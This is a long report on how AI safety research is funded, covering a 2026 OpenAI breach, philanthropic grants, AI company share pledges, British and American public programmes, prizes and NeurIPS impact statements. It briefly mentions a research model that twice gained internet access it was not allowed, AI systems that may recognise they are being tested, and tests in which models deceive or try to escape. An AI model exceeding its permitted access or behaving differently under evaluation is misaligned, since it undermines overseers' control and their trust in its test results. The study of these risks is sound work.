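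OpenAI's accident did not make its rivals stop either. Altman discussed a joint pause with other labs, but Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. Many other companies were more worried about new restrictions. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how Nvidia and dozens of others formed an alliance to build freely available AI for defence against hackers. Many of them also urged the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. Some lawmakers responded with an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) links to incidents at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

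The response could also fade with time. The Next Web cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, before an expected public offering. OpenAI denies this and says the leaders of that work report to Jain. In both accounts, separate people now handle areas such as biology and hacking. This could put safety experts closer to the engineers who build the models, but it could also leave nobody responsible for the overall risk. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the previous head of safety systems and the head of ethics had left.

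OpenAI's response showed little sign of fading by November. The company had paused training a second time, held back a model and added new rules. However, the September pause suggests that the August measures had not solved the problem, because a research model had again gained internet access it should not have had.

The breach did fairly little damage, so OpenAI could learn from it and carry on. A more serious accident might create a stronger incentive to invest in safety research, but only after causing the harm that the research is supposed to prevent.

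## Philanthropic funding from the 2015 grants to the 2026 share offerings

Charities can pay for safety research that companies have little reason to fund, regardless of customer demand or past accidents. For about ten years, a few wealthy donors funded such research on a small scale. The sums grew enormously in 2026, at least on paper, because AI company owners promised to give away a large part of their shares.

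### From $7 million to $160 million

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, ran the first large round of grants for AI safety research in 2015. Elon Musk had given it $10 million, and it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. Open Philanthropy, which added about $1.2 million to that round, soon became the field's main funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then still a non-profit, and received a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

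Independent research groups later received grants of a similar size. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy had given more than $9.4 million in general support to Redwood Research, one of the two safety organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. By 2026, Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from the same funder, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

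In July 2026, a new non-profit called Resolution announced that it would receive $160 million from Coefficient Giving, about 23 times the whole 2015 round. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026)). The grant is less than 2% of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent in 2025.

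Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the grant is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

### What Resolution plans to do

Resolution brings together researchers from the alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. They think frontier labs mostly react to problems. A lab tests a model in controlled situations and corrects the bad behaviour it finds, but has no good explanation of when the correction will fail. Resolution is looking for reasons to expect good behaviour before anyone trains an AI system much smarter than people.

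One possible reason is a mathematical proof called an asymptotic guarantee. It would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning methods but not for the neural networks in modern AI. Resolution does not expect to produce one for them, so it plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then run experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

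Debate between AI systems shows why Resolution wants several kinds of theorist in one organisation. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. But that result is useless if ordinary training never leads them to that strategy, and finding out whether it does requires a theory of how neural networks learn. Resolution thinks safety research at frontier labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. If Resolution is right, the grant pays for theory that companies would otherwise neglect.

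Resolution aims to have 40–80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. It will pay them well above the usual non-profit and academic rates, but it won't match the shares that frontier labs offer. It will also buy computing power for experiments and for AI systems that help with proofs and programming, but it plans no large training runs. A small part of the money will go to researchers elsewhere and to services the whole field uses.

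Resolution accepts that all its approaches could fail. It also warns that AI systems make hard-to-catch mistakes in work that depends on a researcher's judgement. If it finds mainly obstacles, it intends to publicise them, which is one reason its founders did not join a frontier lab. Resolution only started in June 2026, so it is too early to know whether labs will use its results.

### Anthropic's promises

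Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Charities that own shares in a company can sell them for cash much more easily once the company is publicly traded.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that 5% of its shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put those shares at $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about $75 billion.

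The fund may grow under a rule in Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The board may add up to 2% of the shares each time their price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offering price. The price must stay above the new milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days. Anthropic would therefore have to be worth roughly $2.25 trillion before the first addition and $3.4 trillion before the second, and the board could still decide against either.

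Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it is not an independent charity. The company's board will decide who gets the money until it approves another arrangement. Shortly after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026)).

Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. About half of the company's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme, and Olson reports that the company could add three dollars to each dollar early staff gave. Together with the new fund, these promises cover about 20% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $300 billion at the offering valuation.

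Anthropic has not announced that any of this money will go to safety research. It says its own safety research has both a public benefit and "for-profit value", so it keeps that work inside the company. Its main example of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Safety research that would benefit the public without earning Anthropic anything has no obvious place in this plan, although it is the kind that most needs a donor. The board could still choose to support it, and 1% of a $75 billion fund would pay for nearly five grants the size of Resolution's.

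### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had an interest in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

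The OpenAI Foundation's spending has grown quickly. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to Granted AI, and about $41 million in 2025. By December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation. But it does not count as a private foundation, so it can hold its shares for longer.

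Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead" in life sciences and what it calls AI resilience. The programme begins with four areas: preventing deliberate pandemics, protecting important computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and AI's effects on young people. The work on human control is clearly safety research, but the other areas include a lot that is not, such as biological defences. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Foundation launches $130M AI resilience push* describes grants for research on alignment and testing as one part of the $130 million effort, so the amount for safety research is presumably well below that total.

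Much of the Foundation's early money has gone to other causes:

- It began its life sciences programme in April with $100 million, including work on Alzheimer's disease.
- It then gave more than $125 million for scientific data that drug developers and other researchers can share, as Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain in *Public Data for Health*.
- Another $50 million went to 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)).

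OpenAI itself has promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*).

The Foundation might do more for safety research through its control of OpenAI than through grants, because it appoints the company's board. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the Foundation's own board. A board that wanted more safety research could tell OpenAI's managers to give that work more staff and computing power, though this would reduce the Foundation's income from its share of the profits.

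### Pledged, available and spent

Headlines about this money often combine promises, shares and cash. A founder's pledge is a promise about shares that the founder still owns. Shares in a fund are available in principle, but the fund has to sell them or give them away before a researcher can be paid. Only the last column of this table is money for safety research:

| Source | Promised or held | Paid out | Announced for safety research |
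|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | Not disclosed | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
| Anthropic's fund | About $75 billion in shares | No grants announced | No amount |
| Pledges and matching by Anthropic's founders and staff | About $225 billion in shares | Not disclosed; matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025 | No amount |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million in 2025 and several hundred million in 2026 | Part of the resilience programme |

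The share values are rough estimates and change every day. Anthropic's founders and staff may also give to safety research privately, since several have long-standing ties to the donors and researchers in the field. But the smallest sum in the table's first column is the only one a donor has committed entirely to safety research.

### Money that depends on AI share prices

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood used money from Coefficient Giving to help investigate OpenAI. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. If safety groups expand in expectation of that money, a fall in AI share prices could force them to shrink.

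An accident could shrink a foundation's budget just when the public most needs someone to investigate. Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of shares in one AI company and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $500 million. If an accident halves the share price, the budget falls to $250 million.

A foundation can largely avoid this by selling its shares and buying a mix of other investments. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, allows the fund's shares to be sold. Donors can also commit money several years in advance, as Coefficient Giving did with the unconditional part of Resolution's grant. Some donors may want their wealth to rise with the value of AI companies, so that they have more to spend if AI becomes powerful sooner than expected. This helps only if share prices stay high as AI becomes powerful, and a serious accident could lower them.

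Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. A donor with a large stake in an AI company loses money if researchers find a serious fault in its products. Having several funders protects researchers if one is displeased, but less so when the funders have invested in the same company. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). The main donors behind those three, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, all invested in Anthropic in 2021.

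This does not show that any of them has influenced what researchers publish. Redwood published its own findings on OpenAI's models, and Resolution's founders say they want to be free to warn the public. The risk of influence is greater when a company's own fund chooses who studies that company. As the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund now stands, a researcher who relied on it would depend on Anthropic's board for the next grant.

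### Too few people to spend it on

Funding may also grow faster than the number of people who can use it well. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to technical safety research, the field would receive $2 billion a year, or more than $3 million for each of the roughly 600 technical workers in the 2025 count. At the 21% annual growth rate from the same study, the field would take more than eight years to reach 3,000 people.

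*How to turn money into AI safety?*, a forum post written before ChatGPT's release, explains why funders cannot simply hire faster. New researchers need experienced ones to supervise them. New organisations need founders with a reputation, because funders don't have time to examine every unknown applicant in detail. People usually earn that reputation by working at an existing organisation, so the number of good organisations can grow only as fast as the older ones train people who leave to start their own.

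Looser standards would get the money out faster. But nobody yet knows which research will solve the main problems of AI safety, so funders cannot easily tell good work from work that looks good. One reader of the post warned that large sums could therefore encourage people to study whatever funders seem to like. Another thought that a shortage of money makes this worse, because researchers who keep getting rejected learn to imitate the projects that get funded. Both effects are plausible, and the post offers no data on which is larger.

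Resolution's grant illustrates the problem. Resolution says that a lack of experienced people to found new groups is already holding back spending, and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. Its founding team was already working on alignment at other organisations, so their move adds less research than its headcount suggests. It does not currently plan to hire people who need a lot of supervision, which leaves training them to others.

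It is easier to buy computing power than to hire experienced researchers. Resolution hopes that AI systems will do much of its routine research, and if this works, it would try to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million. Making part of the grant conditional is a sensible precaution because Coefficient Giving can hold back money that Resolution turns out not to need. If automation works well, the shortage of researchers will matter less, but somebody will still have to judge whether the results are right.

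### Paying for work that companies would have done anyway

A grant adds nothing if it pays for research a company would otherwise have done itself. One version of this objection, which circulated in September 2026, treats company spending on safety as an equilibrium, in which companies fund research until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar. If a charity then pays for the same kind of work, companies need to fund less themselves, and total spending returns to roughly where it started.

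The earlier worked example shows how this could happen. The firm was worth $400 billion and did best by spending $6.0 billion on safety, which left a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If a charity pays for $1 billion of equally useful research and publishes it, the firm can cut its own spending to $5.0 billion and face the same risk. The charity has in effect given the firm $1 billion. Total safety spending would rise only if the charity spent more than $6.0 billion.

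The advice to donors is to avoid funding anything that an AI company might do within a few months, and instead to fund more ambitious alignment research, political campaigns, or ways to check that countries are obeying an AI treaty. The objection has become more relevant since the Hugging Face breach, because companies now have stronger commercial reasons to pay for monitoring and security. It applies less to Resolution's theoretical work, if frontier labs do neglect such research.

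The example assumes that the charity's research is a perfect substitute for the firm's own, which often will not be true. Suppose the charity pays for a new method that makes each dollar of safety spending 20% more effective, raising the rate in the example from 0.5 to 0.6. The firm then does best to spend $5.3 billion. The charity has displaced $0.7 billion of the firm's spending, but the risk still falls to about 0.42%.

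Companies also cannot easily replace independence. OpenAI could have hired more of its own staff to investigate the breach, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe their findings. A grant may also fund research earlier than a company would have, and in Gan's model earlier findings are more valuable.

Nobody has measured how much companies cut their safety budgets when charities spend more, and outsiders cannot measure this without regular figures on those budgets. The equilibrium argument is therefore a good reason for donors to ask how much company spending a grant would displace, but they have no way to estimate the amount.

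### Whether small failures are useful

The second and more controversial part of the same argument is that research that prevents small, visible failures also removes the pressure they would have created. Such failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the danger, which leads to more spending and stricter rules. On this view, even a grant that does add to safety research may achieve little in the long run. It could do slight harm if a few more frightening incidents would have led to an international treaty before AI became able to take control from people.

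Supporters of this view do not want donors to cause accidents, and they apply the view only to the period before AI systems could take over. They agree that preventing failures becomes very important after that. They think preventing small failures could do harm, because those failures could lead to work that prevents larger ones, but they accept that the harm might be slight.

The Hugging Face breach only partly supports this reasoning. It led OpenAI to extend its monitoring, but it also led other companies to organise against new restrictions. People might also get used to small failures if they keep happening.

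The reasoning also assumes that failures will stay small if nobody prevents them, and that people can tell when AI becomes capable of causing a much larger failure. OpenAI misjudged its own models before the breach, and a donor who chose not to fund better monitoring, hoping a small failure would provide a useful warning, could easily make the same mistake.

Safety research can also provide warnings without an accident. Researchers can show in a controlled test that a model deceives its users or tries to escape, and then publish the results. Companies have little reason to pay for evidence that alarms the public about their own products, so a charity that funds such experiments can add to both the research and the pressure for reform.

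## Public science funding and prizes

Governments can also pay for safety research that no company would buy, and their budgets don't depend on AI share prices. Britain has tried both a programme that gives grants to researchers in many fields and one that began by staking a large sum on a single idea.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its partners include:

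- the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes;
- British research agencies;
- philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences;
- Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

By February 2026 the funders had raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total was no more than the single grant that was keeping Redwood Research running that year.

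The first round of the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then funded 60, or about one applicant in 13. *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is roughly £450,000. Researchers can also get advice from the institute's alignment team and credits for commercial AI models. At the launch, DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits would be available. Some of the money reaches researchers through national partners. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that four Canadian researchers had received awards through Canada's own safety programme.

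The projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The institute describes three of them:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their questions is what happens when designers can choose what an AI system remembers.
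- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They hope to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

LawZero's project aims to make AI safe by design, a subject on which companies have published little.

The projects have had less than a year to produce results, so it is too early to judge the research. The programme's future is also unclear. In February 2026 the institute said applications for another round would open that summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

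### A £59 million bet on mathematical guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, has given its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The programme began in 2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The original idea was to make an AI system prove that its work was safe. For a power grid, this might work as follows:

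1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write down a safety requirement, such as a chance of a major blackout below one in a million per year.
3. An AI system designs software to control the grid, along with a proof that the software meets the requirement.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof. The engineers use the software only if the proof is valid.

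Nobody has to trust the AI system, because a faulty proof fails the check. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the model and the requirement. If the engineers forget that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, a valid proof will not protect the grid from that storm. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan, Ammann accepts that people will still have to examine these assumptions carefully.

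ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" of this kind. Most of the plan has since changed:

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Languages and software for writing models and checking proofs | A larger version, with more money |
| Specialised AI | £18 million to train AI systems to use the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
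| Practical uses | Physical systems such as supply chains, in two phases | Second phase cancelled; £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects |
| Wider goal | International agreement on gatekeepers | Making society more resilient to AI risks |

ARIA cancelled the specialised AI in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon be able to use the tools without special training. He had already thought that probably no applicant would be good enough to fund. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and the agency's chief executive agreed.

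ARIA's decision not to spend the £18 million is a rare example of a funder asking what a payment would add and then deciding not to make it. If ARIA was right, the money would have bought abilities that companies were about to provide anyway.

The change also moved the programme away from its original purpose. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes cybersecurity projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Containing agents is AI safety research, but protecting devices would be useful even if every AI system did what its developer intended, because people would still use AI to attack those devices. Britain is therefore spending less than the full £59 million on AI safety research through this programme.

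Much of the early work was theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the theory teams were meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models and proofs. Nine other teams worked on practical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A team studying drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and is now testing its methods with companies.

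### Federal funding in the United States

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a dedicated $20 million programme funded by the government and Open Philanthropy. It made the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that autumn. Applicants had to show how they would use mathematics or careful experiments to establish that a whole system was safe, not just that one component worked well. The last deadline for applications was in January 2024.

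Other federal money for this kind of research comes through broader programmes. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology awarded $20 million over five years to an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called AI Quantified to develop mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a new DARPA-led programme on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them harder to attack, but set no budget for it.

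### A mixed fund for a neglected subject

Governments, companies and charities can also share the cost of research that none of them would fund alone. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact. Google's charitable arm is supporting the fund.

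If thousands of companies use AI agents to buy and sell, the agents could together cause a market crash even if each one passes its own safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) asks for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents fail, secure ways for agents to identify each other, and ways to monitor them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the type of project. Companies are expected to solve some of these problems for commercial reasons, and the grants are meant for the rest.

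Companies have little reason to study these risks on their own, partly because it is unclear whose agent would be at fault in an accident. But a company that won't pay the full cost of fixing a shared problem may still pay part of it. The funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

All these programmes mainly use grants, which pay researchers whether or not their work succeeds, though funders can attach conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund that pays up to £200,000 per project. It normally pays in monthly instalments after researchers report on agreed milestones, and a team that meets them gets paid even if it finds nothing useful. Applicants must propose work that would not happen without the money.

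A prize pays only for success. The funder doesn't have to guess which team is best, and it keeps its money if everyone fails. The teams carry the risk instead, so a team that cares only about money will enter only if

chance of winning × prize > cost of trying.

Suppose a funder offers £10 million for solving a problem, and that trying costs each team £2 million. Each team has a 30% chance of finding a solution, independently of the others. If several succeed, the funder picks one of them at random. (All these numbers are inventions.)

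| Teams that enter | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each team's chance of winning | Each team's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | £3.0 million |
| 2 | 51% | 25.5% | £2.6 million |
| 3 | 66% | 21.9% | £2.2 million |
| 4 | 76% | 19.0% | £1.9 million |

Three teams enter. A fourth would expect to lose money, so the funder would have to raise the prize to about £10.5 million to attract it.

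The prize costs the funder £6.6 million on average. Grants to the same three teams would cost £6 million and give the same chance of success, if the funder could identify those teams in advance. With the prize, each team would also need £2 million before it started, which a company might have but a university group probably would not.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a certain amount of a product at a set price if someone makes one that meets the buyer's requirements. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers earned the money by supplying doses, so they had a reason to build factories as well as develop a vaccine. A government could similarly promise to buy a tool that detects a stated share of attacks on an AI system, so that the seller would be paid for a usable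 tool rather than just an idea.

### Why alignment is hard to buy this way

The funder has to know whether a team has succeeded, but there is no agreed test for alignment. An AI system that behaves well in every experiment may have recognised that it was being tested, and a method that works on current models may fail on stronger ones. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute told the British government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

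Mistakes by the judges can ruin a prize. In the example above, suppose the judges would recognise a real solution only half the time. Even a team with no rivals would then have a 15% chance of winning, worth £1.5 million, which is less than its costs, so no serious team would enter.

Suppose somebody can produce a convincing but useless solution for £100,000 and has a 5% chance of fooling the judges of a £10 million prize. That entry is worth £500,000 on average, five times its cost. The prize would drive away real research and attract imitations. A larger prize would bring back some of the serious teams but also make cheating more profitable.

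Prizes work better for narrower problems with a clear test. ARIA's proof checker is a good example of such a test, because a funder could pay for any software that came with a valid proof of a stated security property. But nobody knows how to write "does what people intend" as a mathematical requirement for a general-purpose AI system.

Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists £15 million for a planned British prize for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare. The prize is not for alignment.

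### Two prizes that were tried

Private organisations have run small prizes for alignment research. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for training methods that would make an AI system report truthfully what it knows. The contest's main example was an AI system guarding a diamond. If a thief replaced the diamond and put a fake picture in front of the camera, the system might know about the theft but give the answer a person watching the screen would expect.

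The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The judges looked for situations where each method would fail. Nobody solved the problem, but the judges rewarded proposals that offered useful ideas. In practice, the awards were more like small grants paid after the work than a prize for a solution.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began later in 2022, used a more objective criterion. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might reveal problems that would grow as AI improved. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and none of the larger prizes. Researchers at Google then tried the 11 tasks on a bigger model and found that performance kept getting worse on only four and had started to improve again on six.

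The contest gave other researchers a set of tasks to study, which was a useful result for $55,000. But the later experiment shows how difficult it would be to award a large prize for a lasting solution, because even a clear pattern across many models did not reliably predict what the next one would do.

### Whether public money is easier than regulation

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) argues that governments should spend much more on alignment research while stricter rules are politically infeasible. Few voters were thinking about AI risks at the time, and politicians feared falling behind other countries. Research that protects national security is less divisive than regulation, and countries without a frontier lab can contribute to it. Fox adds that even failed research would be useful, because governments would learn that the problem may be too hard to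 solve in time.

Fox estimates that the world was spending less than $400 million a year on alignment. Under a proposed Global Alignment Fund, 11 countries with a combined GDP of about $60 trillion would contribute 1% of their government research budgets. If these countries spend an average of 3% of GDP on research and governments provide a fifth of that, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year, or about nine times Fox's estimate of existing spending.

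British policy gives this argument some support. In October 2026, the government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The November budget then included £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Yet the institute still had no legal power to make companies hand over models for testing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be open about their work and offered them the institute's help.

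However, governments may also find it easy to redirect spending that was easy to approve. Most of the new British money is for testing, security and defences against biological threats, and the government has not said how much will go to alignment research. Fox's main assumption has also weakened since the Hugging Face breach, because governments are now far more attentive to AI risks and may be more willing to regulate. A government could even put off difficult rules by announcing a research budget instead.

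### Pay, speed and access

Public bodies struggle to match the salaries at AI companies, but the AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as very effective at bringing talented people into government despite the lower pay. Even if a few dozen people will accept less money to do work they think is important, thousands might not.

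Public funding is also slow compared with AI development. Applications for the Alignment Project closed on 10 September 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and the institute announced the awards about five months later. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to confirm its much larger grant to Resolution. The Challenge Fund aims to decide within about ten weeks, so government rules don't require long delays. But a three-year project can become out of date even if it is approved quickly, as ARIA's experience shows.

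Lack of access to frontier models is harder to fix with money. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill to test models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this arrangement has been under threat. University researchers usually have even less access. Credits let them send a commercial model questions and study its answers, but not examine its internal workings or repeat its training. They can study open models in full, though the results may not apply to the most advanced private ones.

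Companies could offer better access to their models in return for influence over the research. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. Outside reviewers help limit this influence, but a government that depends on companies for money and models may find it awkward to fund research that embarrasses them.

### Safety tools that also improve capability

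Public money can speed up capability research too. Dalrymple expects frontier labs to use ARIA's free tools to train more capable models. A lab could ask a model to write software along with a proof that it meets a specification, then use the proof checker to grade the answer. Ordinary software tests cover only some cases, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Cheating is much harder with a proof, which has to cover every case in the specification.

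Dalrymple thinks this benefits both sides, because models that are better at proofs would make ARIA's tools more useful for safety. But the same training could also make the models better at programming and mathematics in general. The Stanford project in the Alignment Project raises a similar question, since its researchers will test whether their method makes training faster as well as more predictable.

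Keeping such results secret would limit their use by capability teams, but it would also stop other safety researchers from using and checking them. ARIA has chosen to make its tools open by default, so the benefit for safety depends partly on whether labs use them to check AI systems' work or only to train more powerful systems.

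## Professional norms and academic rewards in machine learning

Funders can pay for safety research, but researchers still decide which problems to study and how seriously to take a funder's conditions. The risk researcher Seth Baum argued in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) that these decisions depend heavily on what researchers want and what their colleagues respect.

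### When people do not share a rule's aim

Baum divides the ways of promoting safer AI into extrinsic measures, which change the rewards and penalties researchers face, and intrinsic measures, which change what researchers want to do. Laws against dangerous designs and grants for safe ones are both extrinsic, as were most earlier proposals. These proposals assume that researchers would otherwise choose something else, so someone has to check what they do and punish those who disobey.

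People's reaction to a rule can matter more than its enforcement. Dog owners generally obey laws requiring them to clean up after their dogs, although officials rarely enforce these laws. But some people believe that a constitutional amendment against flag burning would lead Americans to burn more flags, because it would turn the act into a protest for free speech. If AI researchers saw a safety rule as censorship, they might resist it in the same way.

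Baum therefore considers intrinsic measures at least as important as extrinsic ones. Researchers can build a norm that safety is part of good work and stigmatize work that ignores it. They are more likely to listen to a warning from someone they respect. Framing also matters, because an engineer who resents being told that AI is dangerous may still enjoy the technical problem of making a system hard to attack.

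In 2017, there was little research on promoting safe AI, so Baum used examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. These examples show that attitudes can decide whether a rule works, but not that anyone can change those attitudes on purpose. Some evidence from machine learning itself has since become available.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

Machine-learning researchers build their careers largely by publishing at a few conferences, including Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". Researchers doing purely theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

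The organisers were unclear about how a broader impact statement could affect a paper's acceptance. They said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*).

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, and the rate ranged from 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning to 25% in theory. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. Words meaning "positive" appeared more often than words meaning "negative" (4.6 against 3.6 per statement), although this is a crude measure of what people wrote.

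Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements. About 24% discussed bias, 19% privacy and 6% jobs. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, at 30%, and many researchers presented it as a benefit without explaining how it would help society. Some statements mentioned only benefits, and one said that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

A few teams took the task seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some team members had worked mainly on that analysis.

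In a small survey of 50 people, most of whom had submitted papers, the majority had spent less than two hours on their statement about social effects, and respondents described the task as a "burden". At two hours each, the conference's 9,400 or so submissions would have taken about 19,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's full-time work. People trained in assessing social effects did little of that work, since only 16% of those surveyed had asked for outside help.

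Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives. Researchers had to write the statement, but it did not have to meet any quality standard, and they received little official guidance. Some may also have confused it with the impact sections of grant applications, which encourage applicants to describe benefits.

### From a statement to a checklist

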